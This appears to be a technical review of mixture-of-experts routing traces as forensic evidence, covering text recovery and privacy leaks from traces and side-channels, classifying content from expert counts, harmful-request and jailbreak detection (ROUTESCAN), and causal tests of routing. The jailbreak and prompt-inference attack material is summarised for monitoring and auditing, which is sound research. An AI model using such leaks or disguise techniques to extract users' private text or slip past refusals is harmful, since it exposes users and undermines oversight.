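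A genuine transcript can also fail the test if its tokens are misaligned with the trace. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) describes a system that turned a model's displayed text back into tokens and lost up to seven special control tokens, which the software had hidden from the reader. This shifted the text relative to the trace by a fixed number of positions. An investigator who ignored the shift could mistake a genuine transcript for a forgery, so saving the original token IDs is much safer than saving the displayed text.

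A match between transcript and trace shows only that the trace came from running that transcript through the model. A provider that rewrote the transcript could also run the new version and save the trace from that run.

### Deleted prompts, stored traces and hardware leaks

A provider that deletes its users' prompts after a month but keeps the routing traces has probably kept most of the text in a less convenient form. Nuriyev and Kulp advise providers to treat routing data exactly as they treat the tokens, which in practice means applying the same access rules and deletion date. If capture software fails and leaves an entry from someone else's request in a trace, that entry can also disclose a fragment of that person's text.

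Recovering text from some models may not require a trained decoder. For DeepSeek-V4's three hashed layers, anyone who has the hash function can list the tokens that would produce each recorded choice. If few tokens share the same choices across all three layers, a lookup table would recover text of any length.

Keeping only the total number of tokens sent to each expert is safer, but these counts can still reveal information about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026) tests this on a mixture-of-experts model for DNA. From the counts for 1,024 tokens, a simple classifier picked the right source out of 16 groups of organisms 54.9% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. Padding the counts to hide some of the differences reduced this to 25.0%, still four times chance. For language models, the same kind of information can help detect harmful requests.

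Routing data can also expose people whose text was never in a prompt. Tan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular document had been used to fine-tune a model (train it further for a task). The attacker could query the model and see its token probabilities. Adding routing data raised the share of fine-tuning documents correctly identified by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, with 1% of other documents wrongly flagged. The main tests used average routing probabilities, which contain more information than a trace, but some of the leak remained when the routing data consisted only of expert choices. Adding noise reduced the leak only by making the routing data less accurate. A provider therefore probably can't add enough noise to its traces to protect privacy and still use them as precise evidence.

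Not saving traces doesn't fully prevent leaks either, because hardware signals can expose expert choices to another program on the same machine. Ding and colleagues report a 99.8% success rate in inferring patients' private inputs from healthcare records and 92.8% in reconstructing the model's responses. The prompt attack relied on templates, as Nuriyev and Kulp point out, so the first figure doesn't mean an attacker could recover free text that well.

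Some designers of private inference systems also try to hide the choice of experts from the provider. *SecMoE* (2026) presents a cryptographic method that computes only the selected experts without revealing to the server which ones they are. A provider that ran its model this way would have no readable expert identifiers to save, so it could not give an investigator a routing trace.

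## What patterns of expert choice indicate about content and behaviour

Sometimes an investigator only needs to know which language a model was writing, whether it was checking its own work, or whether a user had asked for something harmful, without recovering the text behind a trace. Researchers have tried to infer this by counting how often the router selects each expert. The counts indicate language and some kinds of reasoning fairly well, but investigators can easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in behaviour.

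### Comparing a trace with a baseline

The analyst first counts how many tokens went to each expert at each layer, then divides by the number of tokens so that a text's length doesn't affect the comparison. Let $f^{(i)}_{\ell,e}$ be the share of tokens in text $i$ for which the router at layer $\ell$ selected expert $e$. If a layer used its experts equally, every share would be $k/N$. That is 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. Real routers are less even, so the useful comparison is with other text. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, average the shares over $M$ texts of the kind they are studying and over $M'$ ordinary texts, and subtract:

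$$\Delta_{\ell,e} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f^{(i)}_{\ell,e} \;-\; \frac{1}{M'}\sum_{j=1}^{M'} f^{(j)}_{\ell,e}$$

In their data, most experts had a difference near zero and a few had a large positive one.

Suppose a 400-token answer is in dispute, and the router sent 60 of its tokens to expert 40 at some layer. In a typical answer of that length, it sends about 23. If the router treated each token independently, chance would rarely shift the count by more than about a dozen, so 60 looks like a real signal. But expert 40 might mainly handle digits and mathematical symbols, taking half of those and 2% of all other tokens.

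| | Typical answer | Disputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | 32 | 108 |
| Of these, sent to expert 40 | 16 | 54 |
| Other tokens | 368 | 292 |
| Of these, sent to expert 40 | 7 | 6 |
| Total sent to expert 40 | 23 | 60 |

The router routes each kind of token the same way in both answers, but the disputed answer contains more arithmetic. If the deceptive answers in an analyst's comparison with honest ones had happened to contain more figures, expert 40 would have looked like a deception expert.

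The remedy is to compare digits with digits and words with words, or to choose baseline texts that match the disputed one in topic, language, format and length. Wang and colleagues similarly subtract each expert's average share for the whole dataset when they look for experts linked to one kind of reasoning. This keeps an expert that handles equations from appearing linked to that reasoning just because equations are common throughout the dataset. The expert will still appear somewhat linked to it if that kind of reasoning contains more equations than the rest.

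Even with a good baseline, some experts will look unusual by chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 combinations of layer and expert, so a test that wrongly flags one in a thousand would flag about six in an ordinary text. Rarely used experts are especially prone to this, because a handful of tokens can make them look specialised. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) deals with this by comparing each expert with a simulated one that receives the same number of tokens at random.

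A classifier can combine many small differences. The analyst trains it on texts with known labels, and it learns a weight for each expert's share in each layer. These shares don't record order, so an analyst could instead use paths, such as which expert at layer 6 followed which expert at layer 5 for the same token. With 128 experts per layer, each pair of neighbouring layers allows 16,384 such combinations. Paths therefore need far more labelled text, and the classifiers described below don't use them. The test texts should come from topics or sources that the classifier hasn't seen, because otherwise it can score well just by recognising the topic.

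### What experts specialise in

Early evidence indicated that routers choose experts mainly by token identity. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) lists context-independent specialisation among earlier findings on OpenMoE, an open model from 2024. Its router sent a token such as "ed" to the same few experts in almost any context. As in the arithmetic example above, one expert seemed to specialise in code and mathematics but mostly received equals signs, line breaks and the word "and", which are common in both.

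Not all models route by token identity. Mixtral showed little of this pattern, and in the newer Qwen model that Hayashi and colleagues studied, context clearly influenced routing by the time tokens reached the middle layers.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, rather than sorting tokens or specialising in broad subjects such as biology. They examined hundreds of experts in three open models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages where it had the largest effect on the hidden state, and a language model used them to write a one-sentence description of the expert. A second language model then used the description to distinguish ten new passages that involved the expert from ten that involved others. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that are flagged,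 and accepting every passage would have scored 0.67. One expert in the small model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, responds to the provinces and districts of Iran.

These descriptions are less useful for reading a trace than they appear. Herbst and colleagues chose the passages by the size of the expert's output multiplied by its gate weight, because a selected expert may contribute almost nothing. A trace doesn't show how much an expert contributed. They also found the narrowest specialisation in the tokens that late experts made more likely, not in the tokens that the router sent them. The bracket expert may receive tokens from text on any subject, so seeing it often in a trace suggests LaTeX but not a topic. Herbst and colleagues advise treating the labels as tentative. Ternovtsii and Bilak found a similar mixture in small models they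 trained on Wikipedia, where 44–54% of specialisation followed syntax rather than meaning.

Bandarkar and colleagues ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages through four open models and measured how much routing in each language differed from routing in English. The difference was large in the first and last layers and small in the middle. Routing for mathematical and medical text differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, though this pattern was weaker. The early and late layers are therefore the better place to look for a text's language, and the middle layers for its subject.

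Not every model or language fit this pattern. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts in its first layer for every language. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed the pattern clearly only for languages it can partly process, such as French and Chinese. For Bambara, which all four models handle very badly, routing stayed very different from English routing throughout. Unusual expert choices in the middle layers could therefore indicate an unusual subject, or just a language the model handles poorly.

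Bandarkar and colleagues measured these gaps with the router's probabilities because counts of selected experts varied more from text to text. An analyst working from selections in a trace would therefore need more text for an equally steady estimate. The team used selections to look for individual specialists, defined as experts whose share rose by at least 30 percentage points. In all four models, no expert passed that threshold both for a non-English language and for mathematics or medicine. Weaker overlaps may exist below this strict threshold, but the result suggests that an analyst can separate the effect of language from the effect of subject.

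### Recognising kinds of reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested whether routing shows what a model is doing as it reasons. Qwen3-30B-A3B worked through 330 mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled each of the 78,955 segments (sentences or clauses) in the resulting text as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 219 of the problems, tuned them on 49 and tested them on the other 62. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average F1 across the six labels.

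| Input to the classifier | What it labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest label) | Token | 0.096 |
| Router logits, one layer | Token | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, one layer | Token | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | Token | 0.659 |
| Weighted word counts | Segment | 0.566 |
| Token vectors before the first layer | Segment | 0.624 |
| Router logits | Segment | 0.709 |

Someone with only a trace can't reproduce the results for router logits. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on expert selections alone, from four layers. It scored 0.701 on new problems from its training dataset and 0.561 on other datasets, which covered mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. The selections evidently preserve much of the signal, but a good part of it doesn't carry over to new kinds of problem.

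The link between experts and behaviours carries over to new datasets much better for some behaviours than for others. For each behaviour, Wang and colleagues took the ten experts most strongly linked to it in one dataset and ranked segments from another dataset by how often those experts appeared. They measured the ranking with AUC, the chance that a segment with the behaviour ranks above one without it (0.5 for guessing). The average was 0.768, with 0.863 for reflection, 0.811 for conclusion and 0.631 for execution. Segments with a given behaviour often open with phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me", so wording could explain part of the result. Without the first five tokens of each segment, the average was still about 0.725, so opening phrases are not the main cause, though later words might be.

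Router logits predicted the labels better than the two classifiers that used the words, but those two were weak baselines. One used word counts, which ignore order, and the other used the vectors before the first layer, which contain nothing about context. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a sufficiently good text classifier should match them almost exactly. An investigator with a reliable transcript would do better to read it than to rely on router logits.

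The scores also measure agreement with one model's judgement, since Wang and colleagues report no check against human readers. They come from a single reasoning model, although experiments that altered routing in three others suggest those models have similar experts. An analyst would still have to label new text for each model.

### Detecting harmful requests

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for harmful requests without a token-level trace. The system measures how many GPU threads (parallel strands of work) each expert uses during prefill. Thread counts rose in line with the number of tokens sent to each expert, so they give roughly the same totals as adding up a trace's prefill entries, but don't show which token went to which expert. A linear classifier then uses each expert's share of the load and measures of how evenly each layer spreads its work.

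Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two types of GPU, each time leaving one dataset of harmful prompts out of training. AUC ranged from 0.9189 to 0.9985. This is good evidence that the method works on new collections of harmful prompts if the classifier was trained on data from the same model.

The weak point is the harmless prompts, which Lv and colleagues made by replacing the dangerous words in harmful prompts with safe ones. This controls for sentence structure but leaves vocabulary as the main difference, so a list of dangerous words might separate the pairs almost as well as routing does. They report no comparison with a classifier that reads the prompts, so their results don't show that routing separates the pairs better than the text does. A harder test would include harmless questions that use dangerous words, such as a historian's question about a poison.

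The tests on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, have a bigger flaw. Only the harmful prompts were disguised, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the disguise. This makes the AUCs of up to 1.0000 hard to interpret.

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, roughly the accuracy that Lv and colleagues report, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

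The same paper shows that testing only on familiar data can mislead. Lv and colleagues tried to infer medical details from the expert load of synthetic patient prompts. A classifier seemed able to identify severe cases, with an AUC of 0.765, but this fell to 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, on types of scenario they had kept out of its training data. It had probably learned to recognise the scenarios instead of severity. For cancer-related prompts, the AUC held up, at 0.725 on familiar scenarios and 0.746 on new ones.

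*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found only modest differences between the experts that Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct selected for harmless prompts and those it selected for harmful ones. Siddiky counted the selections for ten prompts of each kind. Of the model's 256 combinations of layer and expert, 216 were selected about equally often in both groups, 22 more often for harmless prompts and 18 more often for harmful ones. Siddiky concludes that safety-related routing in Mixtral is subtle and distributed, with no small set of experts responsible for it.

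That conclusion is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. This was a university course project. Siddiky set the cut-offs after inspecting the same data, didn't test the classification on new prompts, and didn't check how many experts would pass if the prompts were randomly reassigned between the groups. Suppressing five of the experts used more for harmless prompts did reduce refusals from 24 to 14 in 100 harmful requests, but it is hard to say how much the choice of experts mattered without a comparison with five random ones.

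Mixtral may also be an unusually hard case. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares routing for harmful and harmless prompts in three models, using entropy to measure how widely the difference is spread across experts. Counting every selected expert, as a trace does, the entropy was 3.15 for Mixtral, 2.80 for OLMoE and 2.20 for gpt-oss. A likely reason for Mixtral's higher figure is that it has only eight large experts per layer, so each has to do many different things. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that neurons were less specialised in Mixtral than in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. But OLMoE's figure rose to 3.15, the same as Mixtral's, when the prompts included Llama 2's standard system prompt. A baseline therefore needs the same system prompt as the disputed run.

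### What an investigator may infer

If some experts appear far more often than they do for well-matched baseline texts, the investigator can infer that the model was processing something those texts mostly lacked. Identifying it requires labelled examples from the same model. These are easy to make for a language or a format such as LaTeX, and the inference can be fairly firm. For reflection or a harmful request, the pattern justifies examining the run more closely but is too weak to support an accusation.

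With an open model, the investigator can test an explanation by writing versions of the text that differ only in the suspected feature and counting again how often each expert is chosen. If expert 40 is chosen just as often for a harmless calculation, the arithmetic is enough to explain the count.

None of these studies shows that routing reveals something the text conceals, such as an intention to deceive. Their labels came from the text itself. GPT-5.5 labelled the reasoning by reading it, and prompts were labelled harmful because they came from collections of harmful prompts. A classifier trained on such labels may recognise the same kind of content again, but its training included no examples of hidden motives.

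If a full trace survives and a decoder exists for the model, recovering and reading the text will often be better than classifying expert counts. Count-based classifiers are most useful when only the totals for each expert survive, or when privacy rules keep the text from the analyst. They can also reveal a mismatch between records. If the transcript is in English but routing in the late layers closely matches the model's usual pattern for Japanese, the investigator should check whether the trace and the transcript come from the same run.

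## Whether the recorded path explains the output

Suppose a model did write 40 mg in the disputed transcript, and the trace shows that its router selected expert 69 at layer 44 just before the dose. An investigator might claim only that the model used expert 69, since the router selected it. A stronger claim is that the expert had an effect, meaning that "40" would have been less likely without it. The strongest claim is that the expert explains the output, meaning that what it does accounts for the model writing 40 instead of 10.

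A trace alone can show only which experts the model used. To show that the choice of experts affected the output, someone has to change it, run the model again and compare the outputs. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026, none for forensic purposes. They found that changing the experts often makes little difference to the output but occasionally makes a large one, and that how often an expert is used is a poor guide to how much it matters.

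### What the trace leaves out

The dose probably depends on words much earlier in the prompt, such as the patient's weight. That information arrives through attention, and the trace records neither attention nor the shared experts.

Even for the experts it lists, the trace doesn't show what they computed. An expert is a network with many neurons, and different inputs activate different ones. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the leading neurons inside each expert for texts from different domains. Separate sets of documents from the same domain shared 51–76% of these neurons, while documents from different domains shared far fewer. So the same expert identifier can stand for rather different computations in a medical answer and in a computer program.

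### Different experts, same output

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that a model's output doesn't reveal which experts produced it. Two selections that differ in one expert give the same layer output if the experts they share have the same gate weights in both, and the two swapped experts have equal gate weights and equal outputs for the token. If the rest of the computation is also the same, the next-token probabilities are too.

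In the toy model, let "cat" enter layer 1 with the hidden state $(1, 2)$. The router selects experts 2 and 3, with gate weights 0.6 and 0.4. Expert 2 outputs $(1,-1)$. Expert 3 turns any input $(x,y)$ into $(x+y,\,y)$, while expert 4 would turn it into $(3x,\,2x)$. These are different functions, but for this input both give $(3,2)$:

$$\text{experts 2 and 3:}\quad 0.6\,(1,-1) + 0.4\,(3,2) = (1.8,\;0.2)$$
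$$\text{experts 2 and 4:}\quad 0.6\,(1,-1) + 0.4\,(3,2) = (1.8,\;0.2)$$

For the input $(2,1)$, expert 3 would give $(3,1)$ and expert 4 would give $(6,4)$, so the two selections would no longer match.

Equal gate weights are realistic, because the router gives two experts nearly equal weights whenever their scores nearly tie. Exactly equal outputs are much less likely in a trained model. The argument proves that different routes can lead to the same output, but not how often they do. Jin and colleagues only needed to show that this can happen, because they were concerned with training, where the two routes would update different experts.

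One trace is also compatible with many outputs. If the gate weights in the example were 0.9 and 0.1, the trace would still contain [2,3], but the experts' combined output would be $(1.2,-0.7)$.

The example also shows why a claim about an expert's effect has to say what the expert is being compared with. If the investigator removes expert 3 and leaves the other gate weight alone, the output changes substantially, from $(1.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.6,-0.6)$. If the investigator replaces expert 3 with expert 4, the output stays the same. The output therefore depended on expert 3's contribution, but not on whether the router selected expert 3 or expert 4. Some of the experiments below remove experts and others replace them, so they measure somewhat different effects.

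### When another route would have changed the prediction

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the router's decisions in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve hard mathematics problems and kept one correct solution per problem. At each token of a solution, they sampled 32 alternative routes through the final layer. For each route, they added random noise to the router's scores and used it to pick another set of eight experts from the 32 that had scored highest. Every route used eight experts, so it took the same amount of computation as the original. They then recalculated the gate weights and recorded the probability of the token that the model had written next.

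They then grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes: above 90% was confident, 50–90% ambiguous, and 50% or less fragile.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability under the original route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route tested | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Original route was the best tested | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

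The route hardly mattered for most tokens, but for fragile tokens the best alternative route raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was smaller at the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8 points), and ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points at the final layer of three other models.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens. The gap between the original route and the best of 32 random alternatives slightly exaggerates the problem, because the best of 32 will usually look good in hindsight. They also scored routes by the token the model wrote, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the possible improvement where that token was a lucky draw. The original route did about as well as the average alternative, which is the more useful comparison. So for a typical fragile token, an investigator can't say that the model wrote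 it because the router picked those eight experts. Eight others from the same pool would, on average, have made it about as likely, although a few sets would have made it much more likely.

There is some evidence that these differences lead to different answers. The team retrained only the final layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better routes. Both models they tested then solved a slightly larger share of competition problems within a given number of attempts. This shows that routing can affect whether a model solves a problem, though not that it decided any particular answer.

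### Frequent use is a poor guide to importance

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether the experts a router selects most often do the most important work in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It ranked experts by how often the router selected them, which an investigator can calculate from a trace, and by three measures that a trace cannot provide: their average gate weight when selected, the average size of their output, and how much it varied.

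At each of 200 token positions, the researchers removed the selected expert that ranked highest on a given measure and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then restored it and did the same with the lowest-ranked selected expert. If the measure tracked importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have done more damage. They repeated this for every measure at five layers in each model, for a total of 60 tests. No test showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, and every average difference was smaller than 0.23 standard deviations.

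They ran the same test with each expert's gate weight for the token in question. Gate weight predicted importance only at OLMoE's final layer, by 0.231 standard deviations. Recording gate weights would add something to a trace, but an investigator still couldn't use them to identify which expert mattered. With 200 positions per test, the study could have missed small effects, and it tested only models that use many experts for each token. It does show that an expert's importance can't be read directly from selection counts in these models.

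A further experiment suggests why. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight selected experts reduced the probability of the correct next token by only about 8% on average, compared with about 35% at the final layer. The small average effect at early layers is compatible with the gaps that Yoon and colleagues found there, because an average over ordinary text can hide large effects on the few tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain.

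An expert that appears often in mathematical text isn't necessarily one that the model needs for mathematics, so the labels from the previous section need the same caution. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, looked for experts that were needed in this way in Command A+, an open model from Cohere. They picked the 16 experts most over-represented in each of six kinds of text (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general questions), blocked each group in turn, and let the router choose replacements. A group counted as a specialist module if blocking it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than blocking 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance on any related kind. Only the Arabic group passed their stricter statistical test. Blocking the code group harmed performance on code, but it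 harmed performance on mathematics more than a third as much.

Salomone and colleagues appear to have blocked the same 16 expert numbers at every layer, which weakens this result because the numbering doesn't carry over between layers. Each group would then mix specialists with unrelated experts, which could hide real modules.

Sometimes a single expert makes a specific contribution. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the models' preference for "Virginia" over a wrong answer such as "Milan". They weakened this preference by adding noise to the vectors for the road's name, then restored parts of the original computation at the last token of the prompt.

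In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of layer 44 raised the gap between the two answers' logits by 0.901. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.463, about half as much and far more than the average for other selected experts in that layer. In Mixtral, restoring the expert singled out for study was less effective than restoring the other expert selected with it. Restoring the selected pair together was more effective than restoring other pairs, so the effect came from the combination. Both models' traces would list the selected experts in the same form and would not show this difference.

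### Why two runs with different traces may differ for other reasons

Investigators may also want to compare two runs, for instance one with a suspicious instruction in the prompt and one without it. If the traces and the answers both differ, this does not show that the instruction changed the answer by changing the routing. The instruction also changes the hidden states that enter each expert, which can change the answer even if the routing stays the same.

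Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, separate these two causes exactly. They ran models on the same question with and without a worked example in the prompt. Let $h$ and $g_i$ be a token's hidden state and gate weights without the example, $h'$ and $g'_i$ the same quantities with it, and $F_i(h)$ the output of expert $i$, with a gate weight of zero for any expert not selected. The change in the experts' combined output at a layer is then

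$$\underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\,F_i(h)}_{\text{change in routing}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\,\big(F_i(h') - F_i(h)\big)}_{\text{change in what the experts receive}}$$

The routing term includes changes in gate weights as well as in the selected experts. In all seven models measured, the other term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing term.

In three of the models, they then added the routing term to the run without the example, at every expert layer. This changed the most likely next token at 3.1–4.0% of positions, less than half as often as the real example did. Random changes of the same size had 58–74% as much effect as the routing term, so most of its effect came from disturbing the computation at all rather than from the particular change in routing. The other term had far more effect than random changes of its own size. In this setting, the worked example influenced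 the model mainly through what the experts received. A difference between two traces is a reason to run such a test, but it doesn't show that routing caused the difference in the answers.

### Information the model may not act on

Routing can also contain information that has little influence on what the model does. In *RouteVerify* (2026), Du, Rossi and Hu asked nine models to judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. A simple classifier could distinguish correct steps from wrong ones using only router logits, with AUC between 0.80 and 0.88 in the eight models they tested this way. This result left open whether the models' own judgements depended on that information.

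To test whether the recorded path explains the output, researchers recorded the router logits for one solution and inserted them while the model read another. The text stayed the same, and the experts could still produce new outputs. The researchers measured how far the model's preference shifted between "correct" and "incorrect".

Swapping logits between a correct solution and a wrong one can give a misleading result. Suppose the preference for "incorrect" is +1 for the wrong solution and −1 for the correct one, and the inserted logits merely disrupt the judgement, so that both preferences become 0. Each preference has then moved towards the label of the solution that supplied the logits, even though the model used no information about correctness from them. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text fixed and inserting logits first from a correct step and then from a wrong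 one, both taken from a different problem. If the model used the information about correctness, the preference for "incorrect" should have been higher with the wrong step's logits than with the correct step's.

Replacing the router logits at every expert layer changed the judgements of all nine models more than random changes of the same size did, although the difference was barely detectable for OLMoE. Whether the replacement logits came from a correct step or a wrong one made no measurable difference at a single layer, and made a clear difference only in gpt-oss-20b when the logits were replaced at every layer. Replacing the hidden state at one layer produced the expected difference between correct and wrong steps in eight models, so the test could detect such a difference.

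Routing may still have had some such influence in the other eight models. For Gemma 4, the estimate was fairly large but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In six models, though, the data limit any such influence to less than 15% of the total effect of swapping the logits. A classifier could thus detect errors accurately from routing even if the model's own verdict depends mostly on something else.

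### A model with a ledger of its routing decisions

Another approach is to build a model that records more about why its routers chose as they did. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, add a scratchpad: a short vector $\mathbf{s}$ for each token that the routers can read and the experts cannot. It starts at zero, and each expert layer adds a learned update. The router at layer $L$ computes its logits from both the hidden state and the scratchpad:

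$$\mathbf{z}_L = W_x\,\mathbf{u}_L + W_s\,\mathbf{s}_L, \qquad \mathbf{s}_L = \sum_{\ell < L} \Delta\mathbf{s}_\ell$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{s}_\ell$ is the change that layer $\ell$ actually made, after a limit that keeps every number in the scratchpad between −5 and 5. Because the scratchpad is a sum of these changes, its effect on the contest between any two experts $a$ and $b$ is also a sum, with one term for each earlier layer:

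$$(\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b)\cdot\mathbf{s}_L = \sum_{\ell<L} (\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b)\cdot\Delta\mathbf{s}_\ell$$

where $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ are the rows of $W_s$ for the two experts. Javat and Kazakov call this list of terms the routing ledger.

Suppose three layers make the changes $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, -1)$ and $(-0.5, 2)$, and $\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b = (0.4, 0.3)$. The ledger entries are $0.4$, $-0.1$ and $0.4$, so the scratchpad favours expert $a$ by $0.7$. But if the hidden state favours expert $b$ by $0.9$, expert $b$ still gets the higher logit, even though every ledger entry is correct.

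Javat and Kazakov trained two small models with 16 experts per layer and found that the routers relied on the scratchpad. Removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in one model and 69.9% in the other. The ledger was less reliable for identifying which earlier update mattered most. They deleted updates one at a time, let the model recompute everything that followed, and compared the effects with the ledger's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.823 in one model but only 0.369 in the other. A score that also used gradients, which measure how sensitive the result is to each update, reached 0.890 and 0.769.

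They describe the ledger as "not a complete causal explanation of routing", because it leaves out everything that reaches the router through the hidden state. It explains the output even less completely, because it covers how the router chose the experts but not what the experts then did. The scratchpad must also be part of the model during training, so it can't help with a run of a model trained without it.

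### Rerunning the model with one choice changed

If the trace, the exact tokens and the model's weights all survive, an investigator can test directly whether a routing choice affected the output. The investigator first runs the saved tokens through the model with the recorded expert choices, as the next section describes, and checks that the result matches what is known about the original run. The investigator then changes one recorded choice, recalculates the gate weights, and compares the probabilities of the disputed tokens with those from the unchanged replay.

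In the drug example, the test should replace expert 69 at the token just before the dose. Suppose that with the recorded experts, the logit for "40" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "10", which makes "40" about 3.3 times as likely. With another expert in place of expert 69, the gap falls to 0.3, and "40" is only about 1.3 times as likely. That is good evidence that the choice of expert 69 affected the dose, unless replacing other selected experts has a similar effect. If it does, the model was probably close to evenly split between the two doses, and any disturbance would have shifted the probabilities.

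The investigator also has to decide whether to let the routers at later layers run normally after the swap or fix them to the recorded choices. If they run normally, the result includes any routing changes the swap causes there. Fixing them excludes those changes, but may send the hidden state to experts that no longer suit it. The two versions can give different results, so a report of the test should state which one was used.

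*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) shows by example how to separate a routing effect from other effects, though it swaps whole sets of expert choices instead of a single choice. Gu simulated storing OLMoE's key-value cache at low precision, which makes the model's predictions worse and changes some expert choices. To see how much of the increase in loss came from the changed choices, Gu ran the model with each combination of normal or low-precision cache and normal or altered choices. The figures are the increase in average loss over the normal run.

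| | Choices from the normal run | Choices from the low-precision run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cache | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Low-precision cache | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

With the low-precision cache, the altered routing choices added 0.0175, or 23% of the total damage. In five other repeats, the share averaged 31%. With the normal cache, the same choices added only about half as much, so the effect of a routing change depends on what else has changed. This is a pilot study by one researcher, and a test with real low-precision storage was too small to confirm the result. But the design is sound and would suit an investigator who suspects that a faulty server changed an answer.

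Gu also found that a small router margin helps predict where a routing flip will occur, but not whether the flip will improve or worsen the model's prediction. An investigator can therefore use margins to identify close choices, but has to rerun the model to find out which of them mattered.

These tests depend less on the trace than on the weights and tokens, which are enough to run the model and change its expert choices. The trace ensures that the test starts from the original run's choices, which matters most where experts' scores were so close that rounding might have affected the choice. For a closed model, only the provider has the weights, so outsiders need its help to run these tests.

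No one can test every possible change. A 1,000-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B allows about 46 million swaps of a single expert. Testing only the final layer and fragile tokens, at the rate that Yoon and colleagues found, would leave about 66,000. Some of those swaps will have striking effects by chance, so an investigator who finds one should repeat it on new prompts, such as the same question about other drugs.

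## Recomputing a run with and without its routing trace

With ordinary top-$k$ routing, the exact tokens and the weights together determine every expert choice, so a verifier who has both doesn't, in principle, need a trace. A trace helps with recomputation only because arithmetic rounding can differ between two runs on the same tokens.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because the order in which a program adds integers doesn't affect the sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program that runs the whole model in integers. The program split GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 107 billion parameters, across three machines and produced exactly the same values at every layer as on one machine. The routers must therefore have chosen the same experts, so anyone with the tokens and weights could regenerate the trace.

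The integer version doesn't help with recomputing a past run that used floating-point arithmetic. On a 512-token test with a small dense model, its top prediction differed from the floating-point version's at three positions. It is also slow, taking 11.4 seconds for one pass over those 512 tokens with a model of only half a billion parameters. Karim works for the company that makes the program, and the code for checking the preprint's results is promised only for a later release.

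### Why the same tokens can give different numbers

Most models compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common BF16 format keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only every second whole number. If a program rounds after each addition, the order of the additions matters:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

In the first sum, 257 can't be represented, so it rounds back to 256 both times. Real programs often keep more digits while they add, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

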